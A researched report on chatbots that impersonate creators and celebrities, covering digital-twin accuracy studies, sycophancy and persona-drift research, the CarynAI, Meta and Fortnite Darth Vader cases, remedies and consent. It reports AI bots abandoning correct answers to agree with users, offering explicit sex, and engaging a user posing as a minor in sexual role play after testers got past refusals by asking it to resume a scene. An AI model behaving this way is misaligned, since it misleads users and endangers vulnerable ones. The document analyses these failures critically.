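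Peng and colleagues suspected that these tests were too easy, partly because they used well-known surveys and experiments that might have been in the models' training data. They ran 19 new studies with 1,784 people from the Twin-2K-500 panel, measuring 164 outcomes that ranged from attitudes to hiring algorithms to willingness to share a news article. Each person's twin was GPT-4.1 prompted with about 128,000 characters of that person's earlier answers, which covered demographics, personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. The twin then answered the same new questions as the person.

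| What the model received | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All personal data | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Twins given hundreds of a person's answers were no more accurate than twins given 14 facts such as age, education and political party. The difference was 0.002, which is well within chance. A model given no information about the person was almost as accurate. The personal data did help to tell people apart, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.20. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

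They also found five ways in which the twins distorted people:

- The twins were too alike. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average they were closer to the general model's answers than to those of the person they represented.
- They leaned on stereotypes. A twin with all the personal data usually answered much like a twin with only the demographics.
- They represented some people better than others. Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes, and moderate political views and religious habits.
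- They had ideological biases. Compared with the real people, the twins were more trusting of others, more willing to pay taxes for healthcare and more comfortable with algorithmic hiring.
- They were too rational and knew too much, especially on unfamiliar questions that had a correct answer.

A newer model would not obviously have done better. Peng and colleagues tried several others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation from any setup was 0.232. The models' limitations only partly explain the low correlations. When the researchers gave a conventional statistical program the same personal data, along with up to 650 other people's answers to the question it had to predict, its correlation stayed below 0.29. Many of people's answers were hard to predict from the data, which is a less damning conclusion than the paper's title suggests.

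Park's team has since rerun its study with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, with considerably better results. In the current version of the paper, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) count an answer to the General Social Survey as right only if it is exactly the one the person chose, so their percentages can't be compared with the figures in the table. Twins based on demographics alone got 60.4% of answers right, barely more than the 59.3% that comes from giving everyone the most common answer. Twins based on interviews got 69.4%, and those based on both interviews and survey answers got 72.8%. The participants themselves repeated 79.5% of their answers two weeks later. The twins based on both sources also agreed with the real person more often than with a generic simulation (73% against 64%), so the personal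 data clearly had some effect here. Distortions such as exaggerated links between attitudes shrank by about half.

The apparent conflict with Peng and colleagues' findings probably comes mostly from differences in the questions asked. A two-hour life story covers many of the same topics as a survey about work, family, religion and politics. Park and colleagues removed questions that substantially overlapped with the interviews, yet they estimate that the transcripts still state the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and give a basis for inferring about four in ten. In their new studies, Peng and colleagues often asked about things that had little to do with the person's earlier answers. Zhang and Ma's results support this explanation. When they predicted personality answers, using only the data most relevant to personality worked nearly as well as using everything they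 had on the person.

Participants in Park's study also wrote a short paragraph about their background and personality, and twins built from it scored 59.7%, no better than twins built from demographics. Many fan-made bots on Character.AI have roughly this kind of short description, though the underlying model may already know a good deal about a celebrity. In a separate test, the researchers reduced the interviews to bullet points, which kept the content but removed the person's way of speaking. Accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%, so the predictions depended almost entirely on the content of what people had said. A bot could therefore predict a creator's opinions without sounding like them, and presumably could also sound like them while getting their opinions wrong.

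The twins did worst at predicting behaviour. Participants played five economic games with real money, deciding, for instance, how much to share with a stranger or whether to trust one. Richer personal data did not improve the predictions. No prompt-based twin predicted people's choices better than the average choice did, even though participants were fairly consistent when they played again. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act on them. If so, the fourth kind of fidelity will be harder to achieve. Games with strangers are a narrow test of anyone's values, but nothing else in this research comes closer to testing them.

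In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households for 41 years, and tested them on 183 held-back questions. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation was 0.590, about three times the correlation that Peng and colleagues reported. Part of the gap may again come from the questions, which were from the same survey as the data used to build the twins. More information helped, but with diminishing returns. A person's past answers in their original form also worked better than a written summary of the person, at least when the model had all the available data.

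Zhang and Ma tested half a dozen newer models on the Twin-2K-500 data and got accuracies between 67.8% and 72.0%, about the same as the original twins. Most correlations on individual questions were below 0.30, and the twins did no better than chance on about half of the tasks. They also lacked many common human biases. Roughly 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine that carries its own risk, but the twins built on five of the models refused it between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time. When a question about the number of African countries included a misleading anchor, most of the models still gave the correct number, 54.

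Wang and colleagues explain why digital twins that reproduce a population's averages are easily mistaken for accurate models of individuals. If a set of twins matched a population's answers perfectly, and the answers were then shuffled so that each person got someone else's, the averages would not change, but the answers would no longer contain any information about individuals. In their own tests, twins often reproduced the average result of an experiment while providing little information about which people differed from it, and neither newer models nor richer data reliably fixed this.

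Only one of these projects started from text that people had published, as a creator's bot does. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) describes a system from the company Semilattice that groups similar writers of public text and fine-tunes a separate model for each of about 400 groups. A language model turned some of the later text into survey questions with known answers, and the median group scored 0.775 on the accuracy measure defined above. The system is a business tool for simulating small merchants, and it models groups of similar people, not individuals. Its questions also covered only subjects that people had chosen to write about. The score is therefore weak evidence of whether public text can stand in for an interview, although it suggests that such text has some predictive value. Even after the company corrected for language models' tendency to give positive answers, predictions were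 too positive by about 0.4 of a step on the answer scale.

### Whether people can tell the imitation from the original

Survey scores don't measure how convincing a bot is. The closest test on public figures is *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2024). In the study, ChatGPT answered questions from thirty episodes of the BBC debate programme Question Time as the politicians, business people, journalists and others who had been on the panel. On average, a representative sample of 948 people in the UK rated the imitated answers more authentic than the real ones, meaning more likely to have come from the named person. The difference was moderate when they saw one answer at a time and small when they saw both side by side.

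Participants rated real answers as less authentic when the researchers attributed them to the wrong speaker, so they were not simply accepting anything with a famous name on it. Yet they judged about half of the imitated answers to be different in content from what the person had really said, and only about a third to be similar. How authentic an answer seemed was almost unrelated to how similar its content was. The comparison somewhat favored ChatGPT, which produced tidy written prose while the humans were speaking live on television. But a fan would face the same mismatch, and this experiment is the clearest evidence that an imitation of a public figure can be convincing and still get the person's position wrong.

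*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier experiment called the Individual Turing Test, which used ten years of one volunteer's private messages. Current methods for imitating a person failed to fool the volunteer's acquaintances but did far better with strangers. Fine-tuning captured the volunteer's everyday chat style better, while retrieval and memory methods did better on opinions and preferences.

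Wellyanto and colleagues then ran a harder version. A friend or colleague of one of the researchers chatted with two hidden players, the researcher and a system that drew on ten years of his messages, and had to decide which was which. They picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. In ten other rounds, the system played against a friend who was also pretending to be him, and it won seven. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance, and the system imitated only one person. Players had to keep to set topics, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, to prevent questions that only the real person could answer, so the game tested style and personality much more than facts or values.

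Fans probably know a creator better than strangers do, but less well than acquaintances do. A viewer who has watched Marsh for six years knows her catchphrases as well as a friend would, but has little idea what she would say to someone in trouble. If so, a loyal fan would notice when a chatbot gets her style wrong but miss it when the chatbot misrepresents her values.

Role-play benchmarks use larger samples, but their scoring is less certain. Du and colleagues tested models on replies by social media users, messages by Telegram users and lines by characters in novels. When the model had to pick the person's real reply out of four, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 76.2% of the time and GPT-5 71.2%. Writing a reply was much harder. A judge preferred GPT-5's reply to three that didn't belong to the person only 48.5% of the time, and rated its similarity to the real reply at 2.13 on a scale from 1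 to 5. A persona bot has to write its replies, so the results for written replies are the relevant ones. Both models are now more than a year old, and current models may well do better.

Across the models, memory was among the weakest abilities and consistency of opinion among the strongest. The models scored higher on fictional characters than on real people, and *PersonaArena* suggests this may be because fictional characters often have exaggerated traits. A model that imitates Sherlock Holmes well may therefore not do as well with a real person such as Lenny Rachitsky.

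The judge in the writing test was a language model, GPT-5. *PersonaEval* (2025) tested whether such judges could even tell which character was speaking in a dialogue, and found that they were not yet reliable enough to grade role-play. Small differences between models on these benchmarks therefore mean little, but the gap between recognising a person's reply and writing one is too large to dismiss.

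### What carries over to creators

A creator with a large archive can give a model far more text than a survey respondent can, but volume seems to matter less than one might expect. The interviews in Park's study averaged about 6,500 words, while Adam Dorrell, the software executive mentioned earlier, gave his double about two million. When Park and colleagues discarded a random 80% of each interview, accuracy on the General Social Survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The twin studies suggest that the data's relevance to the question matters more.

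Many of the questions fans ask are ones the creator has already answered, perhaps dozens of times, and a bot with good retrieval should do well on those. Peng and colleagues set their twins a much harder task, and their pessimistic results apply to the remaining questions, where a fan asks about something the creator has never discussed or describes a personal situation that changes the answer. Bhavya Sharma, a student of Eric Schwitzgebel's who built a digital replica of him, sees an unavoidable trade-off between fidelity and novelty, because a perfectly faithful replica could only quote and one that improvises freely becomes generic. Fans who want a conversation are asking for some novelty, so some of the answers they get will come mostly from the general model.

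Fame is another difference. In the twin studies, the general model had no information about the participants beyond what the researchers put in the prompt. For a well-known musician, its training data may include thousands of pages. Those pages could supply accurate facts, or they could lead the bot to imitate the musician's reputation, including old interviews and other people's jokes. None of the twin studies tested this. The nearest evidence is the Question Time experiment, in which ChatGPT's answers were not close to what the panellists had said, even though the panellists were famous. That experiment used an older model, however.

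Commercial persona bots probably share the distortions that come from the general model, since they use the same kinds of model. The most serious for creators is the pull towards an average answer. People often follow a creator for unusual views, such as Marsh's belief that most of her viewers should buy nothing. A bot that drifts towards sensible, agreeable and technology-friendly answers would be most wrong about the opinions that distinguish her. A creator with conventional views would hardly notice the problem. Bots can also stray from the persona during long conversations, which the twin studies could not detect because their twins filled in questionnaires.

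These studies also do not test refusals, because a survey twin has to answer. In the procedure that Peng and colleagues used, if a twin's output had a missing value, the software prompted it again until it produced a valid one. This makes sense for simulating a survey, but even a perfect score would not show that a twin would decline to answer when the person would.

Averages can also hide the errors a creator would care about most. Marsh's bot could slightly misjudge her enthusiasm for a hundred sleeping bags without harming anyone. But if it gets all of them right and once tells a fan with a chest infection to go hillwalking, its average accuracy barely falls, even though that one error could harm the fan.

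Correlation across people cannot be calculated for a single creator, because there is nobody to compare her with, but the twin studies suggest a fairly easy test. Marsh could write down her answers to a hundred new questions of the kind fans ask, including some she would refuse, and answer them again two weeks later without looking at the first set. Her bot would answer the same questions, and so would the same general model given only her name. The test would measure how much of the gap between the general model's score and Marsh's agreement with herself the bot closes. On the General Social Survey, Park's best prompted twins closed about 65% of the gap between the demographic baseline and the human ceiling. No company that sells persona bots seems to have published a comparable figure for any of its creators.

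## Why deployed bots say things their creators would not

A persona bot may say the wrong thing because it has too little information about the creator. But even a bot that has been given the creator's opinion can end up agreeing with a fan who disputes it, or revert to habits the general model acquired before it was given a persona. The bot's operator may also have set it up to keep people talking. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another.

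### Gaps and old material

When a fan asks about something the creator has never discussed, the bot usually answers anyway. A language model continues text plausibly, and the creator's archive covers only subjects they had something to say about. A confident opinion is therefore a more plausible continuation than "I've never thought about that".

The clearest example comes from a fictional character. In May 2025 Epic Games added Darth Vader to Fortnite as a character that players could talk to. According to Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*, one player reported asking him whether he spoke Spanish, and he called it "a useful tongue for smugglers and spice-traders". While standing near an officially licensed Jeep, he told another player that the Force was a far more potent ally than any Jeep Wrangler. The joke is funny because Vader has no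 real opinion of Jeeps. If a bot of a real creator made the same joke about a sponsor's car, some fans, and perhaps the sponsor, would take it as the creator's view.

A bot trained on old material can also repeat a view the creator has since dropped, as the model of Daniel Dennett did with robots. CarynAI, the voice bot of the influencer Caryn Marjorie, carried a similar risk. Its developers built its speech and personality from 2,000 hours of YouTube videos that Marjorie had since deleted, according to *A 23-year-old Snapchat influencer used OpenAI’s technology* (Sternlicht, 2023). She had been a beauty vlogger on YouTube before she moved to Snapchat and a mostly male audience. Nobody seems to have documented a specific outdated answer from CarynAI, however.

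### Agreeing with the fan

Companies train models partly on which answers people prefer, and people often prefer to hear that they are right. Models therefore tend to agree with users at the expense of the truth, which is called sycophancy. In spring 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to ChatGPT that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called "too sycophantic and annoying" (Sharon Goldman, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, 2025).

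Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, asked four commercial models 100 questions that each contained a false assumption, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. A second language model played a user who insisted the assumption was true, with a new argument each turn. Within 5 turns, the models had asserted the false claim in 25% to 51% of conversations. Within 25 turns, they had done so in 65% (GPT-5.6 Terra) to 97% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). These figures include 2 to 8 questions per model that it got wrong from the start. The models asserted the false claim less often when it was a stereotype about a group of people, but still did so in 20% to 62% of conversations by turn 25.

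In the models that showed their written reasoning, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses that the researchers analysed. Emotional appeals worked best, weakening the model's position in 44% of the turns that used them. Few fans would argue for 25 turns, and none of these models was playing a real person, but one would expect fans to make emotional appeals. Suppose the man with the leaking tent tells Tilda Marsh's bot that he has had a miserable year and deserves something nice. The bot might recommend the £350 tent even if its prompt contains her advice to buy seam sealer.

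A friendly persona may make this worse. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah and Mishra (2026) gave 13 small open models 275 invented personas, and in nine of the models the more agreeable personas were also more sycophantic. Those models are much weaker than those behind most commercial bots. Still, many creators have built an audience by being warm, and a builder who makes a bot sound warm may also make it more sycophantic.

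### Tuning for paid time

An operator that earns money by the minute or from attention has a reason to prefer whatever keeps people talking. Even without training the model to maximise time, it can get much the same effect by loosening a filter, rewriting the system prompt or choosing the more engaging of two versions. The futurist Amy Webb told the Los Angeles Times that CarynAI's pricing would probably encourage behaviour "we probably would not want in the real world", and gave the example of a bot that listens passively to disturbing fantasies.

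Outsiders rarely see how companies tune their chatbots. The best account from inside a company is The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025). At a hacker conference in 2023, Meta's chatbot proved harder to provoke than its rivals, but more boring. According to employees, product managers then told staff that Mark Zuckerberg was upset that the team was being too cautious. Meta loosened its limits and allowed explicit content in romantic role play. A spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards, but the company did not dispute the newspaper's description of how its bots behaved.

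### The general model's habits

A bot is sometimes blander or more cautious than the creator it impersonates. A general model has already learned a default character, usually a polite, balanced and careful assistant, before anyone writes a persona for it. Adding a persona through a system prompt doesn't remove that training.

When Sternlicht asked CarynAI about its family and birthday, it replied that it was a digital girlfriend without a "physical body or factual biography", although Marjorie, the creator it imitates, has both. The developers may have written this answer to protect her privacy, but general assistants also typically describe themselves this way.

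The effect is easier to see in characters who are supposed to be unpleasant. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that safety training made models less convincing as villains and morally ambiguous characters. Bots impersonating an insult comic or a boxer known for taunting opponents would probably be less convincing in the same way. So would a bot impersonating a film critic who hates most films, if it kept finding something nice to say about each one.

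### Drift over a long conversation

A bot can imitate a creator faithfully at first and less faithfully as the conversation goes on. A common explanation is that the persona instructions normally sit in the system prompt, which stays the same length while the conversation grows, so they influence each reply less.

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models playing eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the manager Michael Scott, for more than 100 rounds. The characters' knowledge, style and consistency all declined, although every conversation was well within the model's text limit. The replies became more like those of the same model with no persona, and by the end 41% fewer word patterns distinguished the two. Larger models also drifted, but less.

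Personas also lasted longer in interviews about the character than in conversations full of practical requests such as recipes and travel plans. A business adviser like Lennybot may therefore lose its persona faster than a bot that mostly chats about the creator's life. Drift also made the characters safer, since they refused more harmful requests later in the conversation. Growing caution in a persona bot can therefore be a sign that it has become less like the creator.

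Newer models also drift from their assigned personas. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,200 conversations, each 28 turns long, in which models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 played a student with ADHD telling a friend about school. Four models scored how strongly the student's symptoms showed. Repeating the whole persona prompt during the conversation cut drift by 35% to 38%, and a short reminder cut it by 22% to 27%. The best method used a second model to check which traits were fading and write a specific correction, which cut drift by 87%.

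A model without a persona can also drift away from its default. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured models' internal activity during simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the usual assistant in coding and writing conversations, but moved well away from it when the simulated user was working through emotional problems or discussing whether AI is self-aware. If persona bots drift in the same way, a fan who asks for a packing list would gradually get a generic assistant, while a fan who confides in the bot might get something that resembles neither the assistant nor the creator. No study seems to have measured either kind of drift in a bot of a real creator. Some fans certainly talk for long enough for drift to be possible, since CarynAI's users spent from ten minutes to several hours a day with it.

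### CarynAI

CarynAI is probably the best-documented case of a creator's authorised bot going wrong. Marjorie was 23 and had 1.8 million followers on Snapchat when Forever Voices, a start-up founded by John Meyer, launched it in May 2023. It combined OpenAI's GPT-4 with the material from her old videos, and fans talked to it on the messaging app Telegram for $1 a minute. (CarynAI's own website gave 2,000 hours as the time spent designing and coding the bot, according to Newshub's *Caryn Marjorie says her 'AI girlfriend' digital twin has gone rogue* (2023), so the amount of video is less certain than it looks.)

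The best-supported figure for its first-week revenue is $71,610, which Sternlicht reports from an income statement that Marjorie's business manager showed her. It covers a week of testing with about 1,000 users. The Conversation's figure of US$70,000 is presumably the same number rounded. The Decoder reports more than $100,000 without giving a source. That figure may include money from after the public launch, since the manager told Sternlicht that a later 48-hour period had brought in six figures.

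Marjorie said that the bot did not engage with sexual advances, that it would "dump" anyone who was rude to it, and that it encouraged users to go for a run or call an old friend. Meyer said that if someone used it for two hours a day, the team "might" start training it, very subtly, to slow down. Sternlicht tested the claim about sexual advances and found it false. The bot didn't start the sexual talk, but it joined in readily once she did. It went further with writers for The Conversation, offering sex itself in pornographic terms.

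Marjorie told Insider that she had intended the bot to be "flirty and fun" and that it seemed to have gone rogue. Sternlicht's follow-up, *The $1-a-minute ‘virtual girlfriend’ bot has seen a surge in users* (2023), reported that the team said the sexual language had surprised them. Sternlicht reasonably doubted this, since sex was an obvious attraction of a paid virtual girlfriend. Marjorie also said that CarynAI accepted only 500 new users a day because some fans had spent thousands of dollars within days, though this cap does not limit what existing users spend.

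At first she could do little to check what the bot said. La Voce di New York reported that the service encrypted its chats and that she could read one only if the user shared it. She later read chat logs and called many of them "so scary" that she wouldn't want to discuss them in real life.

404 Media's *Users Can't Speak to Viral AI Girlfriend CarynAI* reports that the bot stopped working on 23 October 2023, apparently soon after Meyer was arrested for trying to set fire to his own apartment. PC Gamer's *A stable of AI chatbots imitating influencers for erotic roleplay* reports that Forever Voices' bots of other creators, including the livestreamer Amouranth, also went down. Marjorie ended her relationship with Forever Voices and sold the right to use her digital version to BanterAI, a company that offered AI phone calls with influencers. According to The Conversation, Forever Voices kept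 its own version running for some time, though the article does not explain how this fits with the October outage. BanterAI's version was meant to be friendlier and less romantic, but users still became sexually aggressive and the bot still played along. Marjorie shut it down in early 2024 because she felt she no longer controlled it.

The users were responsible for their requests. They pushed both versions towards sex, so a creator who sells private conversation to a similar audience should expect the same. But users don't write the replies, and Marjorie said the replies disturbed her more than the requests. Most of the failure was in the design. Forever Voices charged by the minute for a virtual girlfriend, with a weak plan for overuse and no reliable limit on sexual content. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to turn down sexual requests, so a bot that opened with explicit offers had probably received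 instructions that encouraged them. Marjorie shares some responsibility, because she promoted the bot as a girlfriend and told the public about a limit that did not work.

The vendor's collapse explains the outage and perhaps the stray copy, but not the sexual content, which began months earlier and continued under another company. BanterAI changed the tone in the second version and the same problem came back, so a friendlier persona was evidently not enough without a firm rule about what the bot would refuse.

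### Two licensed voices

Meta and Epic Games both had permission to use the voices, and both had rules against what their bots said in them. The two companies failed in quite different ways.

Meta paid celebrities, including the actors Kristen Bell and Judi Dench and the wrestler John Cena, up to seven figures to use their voices. According to The Wall Street Journal's sources, Meta assured them it would keep the voices out of sexually explicit conversations. Nusca (2025) adds in *Meta changes AI chatbots after report* that the contracts restricted such use. From January 2025, the newspaper held hundreds of test conversations with Meta's bots. Meta AI, the company's general assistant, took part in a graphic sexual scenario in Cena's voice with a user who had identified herself as a 14-year-old girl. In another conversation, the tester asked what would happen if the police walked in after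 a sexual encounter with a 17-year-old fan. The bot described Cena's arrest and the end of his wrestling career in the first person.

Cena had licensed his voice, and the general model generated the character that spoke with it. The bot with Bell's voice likewise talked about romantic encounters as Princess Anna from *Frozen*, and Disney objected that it had never authorised this. Meta called the tests manipulative and "hypothetical". That criticism is fair about frequency, because the newspaper was looking for failures and did not report how often they occurred. But the tests did show that the protections were weak, since testers could regularly get past a refusal by asking the bot to return to the previous scene. Meta later sharply restricted explicit audio in the licensed voices and blocked accounts registered to minors from sexual role play with Meta AI.

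Fortnite's Darth Vader spoke in the voice of James Earl Jones, who had died in 2024. The Walt Disney Company said his family approved the project. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated the replies, and Epic added filters and a long list of banned subjects, including sex and politics. On the first day, a player swore at Vader and he swore back. In another clip he appeared to use an anti-gay slur, which Epic attributed to a player's prompt about "carcinogens". Epic fixed the swearing within 30 minutes, according to its statement in GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*. It also programmed Vader to leave the squad of any player who kept trying to make him break the rules.

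Vader's failures came mostly from players who were trying to cause them and from filters that missed some of the attempts. Epic's instructions matched its commercial interests, since neither it nor Disney gained anything from a swearing Vader. Meta's users also pushed its bots, but some bots escalated by themselves, and the company had deliberately allowed romantic role play. Epic probably responded faster because it was fixing a bug, while Meta had to restrict something it had chosen to allow. The risk of confusion also differs, because hardly anyone would conclude that Jones held Vader's opinions, whereas a bot that says "I" in Cena's voice, about Cena's career, is speaking as a real person.

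### What retrieval, topic limits and human review can fix

Three measures each help with some causes of these mistakes but do almost nothing about others: having the bot answer from the creator's own words, having it avoid topics the creator lists, and having people check its conversations. A company selling persona bots could present these measures as known solutions to early mistakes.

| Cause | Retrieval | Topic limits | Human review of past chats |
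|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Strong, if the bot declines when it finds nothing | Only on listed topics | Finds some cases afterwards |
| Old material | Strong, if the software prefers recent passages | Only on listed topics | Works if the reviewer knows the creator's current views |
| Agreement with the fan | Weak | Only on listed topics | Finds some cases afterwards |
| Tuning for paid time | None | Blocks some of the worst results | Weak, if the operator profits from what the reviewer finds |
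| The general model's habits | Partial | None, and may add caution | Good at finding repeated blandness |
| Drift | Probably partial | None | Works only if reviewers read long chats to the end |

Retrieval is the best remedy for missing or outdated information, but sycophancy mostly has other causes. The models in Tang and colleagues' study often agreed with the user even when their reasoning still contained the right answer, so putting the creator's opinion in the prompt would not reliably stop a bot from contradicting it. Repeating the persona reduced drift in Leins and colleagues' study, and retrieval may do the same because each search brings some of the creator's words back into the conversation. Nobody seems to have tested this on a creator's bot.

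Topic limits only work on subjects that someone thought of in advance. Epic had a long list of banned topics, but Vader still swore. The list could not have stopped his remark about the Jeep either, because nobody would ban a licensed product as a topic. For CarynAI, a working limit on sexual content would have prevented most of what upset Marjorie, but the bot would still have agreed too readily about everything else.

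Human review before a reply goes out could in principle catch errors from every cause, but it removes the reason for having a bot. Marjorie said she saw between 100,000 and half a million Snapchat messages a day. At ten seconds each, reading 100,000 replies would take about 278 hours. Checking a sample afterwards is realistic, and Delphi already lets creators monitor conversations. But this requires records, which privacy protections can make unavailable. CarynAI's chats were encrypted, so Marjorie could not read them either. Disney said that Epic would not store the audio or transcripts of conversations with Vader. This protects players, many of them children, but leaves Epic to learn about failures from players' reports and online clips.

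None of the three remedies changes what the operator earns from a longer conversation. A flat fee would weaken the incentive to prolong chats, and so would a contract that barred the operator from loosening the bot's limits without the creator's agreement. For drift, the strongest remedy tested so far is a second model that detects fading traits and corrects them, which a company could run without anyone reading the chats. The second model would need a good description of the creator, including what the creator would refuse to say.

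## What a creator would have to consent to

Caryn Marjorie agreed to CarynAI and promoted it, but she later found many of its chats frightening. It is unclear whether her consent to the bot covered those replies. The same doubt applies to every authorised bot, because nobody can list in advance what a language model will generate.

### The usual conditions

Much of the thinking about consent comes from medical research. According to *Identifying facilitators of and barriers to the adoption of dynamic consent*, a review of consent in digital health, the Nuremberg Code required consent to be voluntary and informed, and the Declaration of Helsinki required researchers to explain a study's purpose, risks and benefits. People now generally expect consent to be specific to a stated use and revocable as well.

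Being informed is probably the hardest condition of consent for a persona bot to meet. Neither a surgeon nor a bot vendor can predict exactly what will happen. But a surgeon can tell a patient how often earlier operations went wrong, while no vendor seems to publish an error rate for its creators' bots. The philosophers Danaher and Nyholm (2024) offer a partial remedy in *The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates*. They say people must know who is copying them and why, and should be able to try the copy before its release and veto it. Tilda Marsh, the invented camping-gear reviewer, would learn much more from a trial than from a sales pitch, but asking the bot fifty questions of her own would not show her how it treats a lonely fan on the ninetieth message.

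Specific consent is normally consent to a particular act. Marsh can't approve a chatbot's sentences in advance, so she would have to approve subjects, audiences and purposes instead. Psychiatrists face a similar problem with models of their patients' behaviour. *Digital doppelgangers in psychiatry* points out that patients may not be able to anticipate what such a model will infer about them, and recommends detailed, continuing consent that they can change or withdraw at any time.

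A creator's circumstances might prevent their consent from being voluntary, though nothing about the technology does. Danaher and Nyholm mention employers who propose to duplicate their staff, and an employee may find it hard to refuse. A young creator is under similar pressure if their manager wants a bot and their rivals already use one to answer every message.

Withdrawing consent can prevent future conversations with a bot, but fans will still remember past ones. Creators need a way to withdraw partly because they change. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) argues that a clone and its original inevitably diverge, and that the best a clone can do is change as the original would have, "same climate, different weather". Danaher and Nyholm would ask for fresh consent when someone plans to change the bot's form or use. A change in the creator seems an equally good reason to ask again.

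### Six separate permissions

"You may make an AI version of me" combines at least six permissions. Marsh could grant any of them and refuse others.

- Past work. She might let a company index her reviews so that viewers can search them, without letting any bot say "I". Private notes and interviews need a separate permission. *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025), on chatbots that copy their own users for mental health support, warns that a clone's output can reveal the data that went into it.
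- Name and voice. She might accept a text bot but refuse a cloned voice, because a fan can record a spoken answer and pass it on without the label.
- Topics. She might agree to tents and rucksacks but not to her divorce, or to medical advice for hillwalkers.
- Intimate conversation. Agreeing to a friendly bot is not agreeing to a flirtatious one, and agreeing to flirtation is not agreeing to explicit sex. An explicit reply that went beyond what Marjorie wanted from CarynAI might be exactly what Lily Phillips agreed to sell.
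- Sale to others. Marsh may trust the people who run her bot today but know nothing about whoever buys their company.
- Use after death. She might like her old reviews to stay searchable, but not want her bot to recommend tents that came out after her funeral.

The last permission, which only the creator can give, is for impersonation after death. Danaher and Nyholm think that anyone who wants to duplicate a dead person should normally have asked while that person was alive. If nobody asked, they suggest waiting, perhaps for about the 70 years that copyright often lasts after death, because the dead person's interest seems to weaken with time. Other people's interests may also count. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* applies their principle to Holocaust testimony, where a duplicate contributes to collective memory as well as to the memory of one witness.

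### What consent protects

*Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) examined many of the possible harms before ChatGPT existed. It defines a mimetic model as one trained on a specific person's data and designed to simulate what that person would do in new situations. There are four roles: the target, whom the model simulates; the builder, who makes it; the operator, who uses it; and the interactor, who deals with it. The paper calls the builder the "creator", but in this report "creator" means the person with the audience. With CarynAI, Marjorie was the target, Forever Voices was the builder and operator, and Marjorie's fans were the interactors.

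In one example of lost income, an online tutoring company has one very popular tutor. It uses a model of him when he is ill, finds that customers are just as happy, and wonders whether it still needs him. He would lose his job to a machine that is valuable only because it resembles him, whereas automation usually replaces people doing generic work with generic machines.

Creators who sell bots of themselves may not lose any income from their other work. The spiritual teacher David Ghiyam charges $15,000 an hour for private coaching and as little as $1 a month for his AI version, according to Gizmodo's *Self-Help Ghouls Are Charging People Absurd Prices to Talk to Impersonator Chatbots*. Hardly anyone who chooses the bot would otherwise have bought the coaching. But if a stranger ran the bot, Ghiyam would lose the subscription income and perhaps the chance to sell his own bot.

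McIlroy-Young and colleagues argue that a more accurate model can do more damage to a person's reputation. People treat a bot that is constantly wrong as a caricature and blame the software for its mistakes, but if the bot is usually right, they attribute its occasional offensive remark to the person. Invented quotes can also remain attached to someone's name for decades. Obituaries of Mark Felt, the secret source in the Watergate scandal, credited him with the advice "Follow the money", which came from the screenwriter of *All the President's Men*. Greater accuracy therefore would not make consent less important.

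A chatbot can harm a creator's dignity without fooling anyone. A user may know that Taylor Swift isn't inviting him to her house, but she could still reasonably object to a company making sexual advances in her name. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ask what harm a teaching assistant suffers if students verbally abuse a model of her, but leave the question open. Sexual use seems the clearest case of harm to dignity. Tech Policy Press' *Deepfakes and Beyond* argues that a US law against non-consensual intimate images should also apply to interactive duplicates.

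Control of identity is harder to define, and it can matter even when a bot has cost its subject no money and said nothing shameful. A sponsor could rehearse its pitch on Marsh's bot forty times before meeting her, trying flattery one time and pity the next. McIlroy-Young and colleagues describe a job applicant doing this with a model of the interviewer. People normally have to reveal something about themselves to find out what persuades someone, and a model removes that protection. Marsh may have agreed to let fans ask her bot about tents without considering this use.

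### What people say about being cloned

An earlier study by Lee and colleagues named one reaction "doppelganger-phobia". According to Liu and colleagues, the study identified the risks that a clone could exploit someone's persona and cause "identity fragmentation", a threat to how people see themselves. *Digital Doppelgangers* (2025) also treats fragmentation as a central concern about clones of living people.

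Liu and colleagues held 38 interviews with 32 ordinary social media users aged 19 to 34. They first showed 14 people a workbook of eight imagined uses for a clone, such as liking friends' posts, turning down invitations and writing about trending topics. Six of the 14 also supplied 100 messages each for clones, which their friends chatted with for five minutes. The six then came back to read the conversations.

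Participants liked the idea of saving effort, but many worried that a clone might express opinions they didn't hold. The researchers concluded that people may know too little about an unfamiliar subject to give informed consent to what a clone posts about it. Creators have the same problem. Marsh can judge whether a bot states her views on tents correctly, but if it starts discussing water policy, she may not know what she thinks and so can't check what it says.

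All the potential owners said they would take responsibility if a clone behaved badly. Most would contact the other person directly, and many would partly blame the developers. "If I consented to this then it is kind of on me," one said. Some participants also expected to start acting more like their clones to seem consistent. A creator whose bot has been charming a fan for months might feel the same pressure when meeting that fan.

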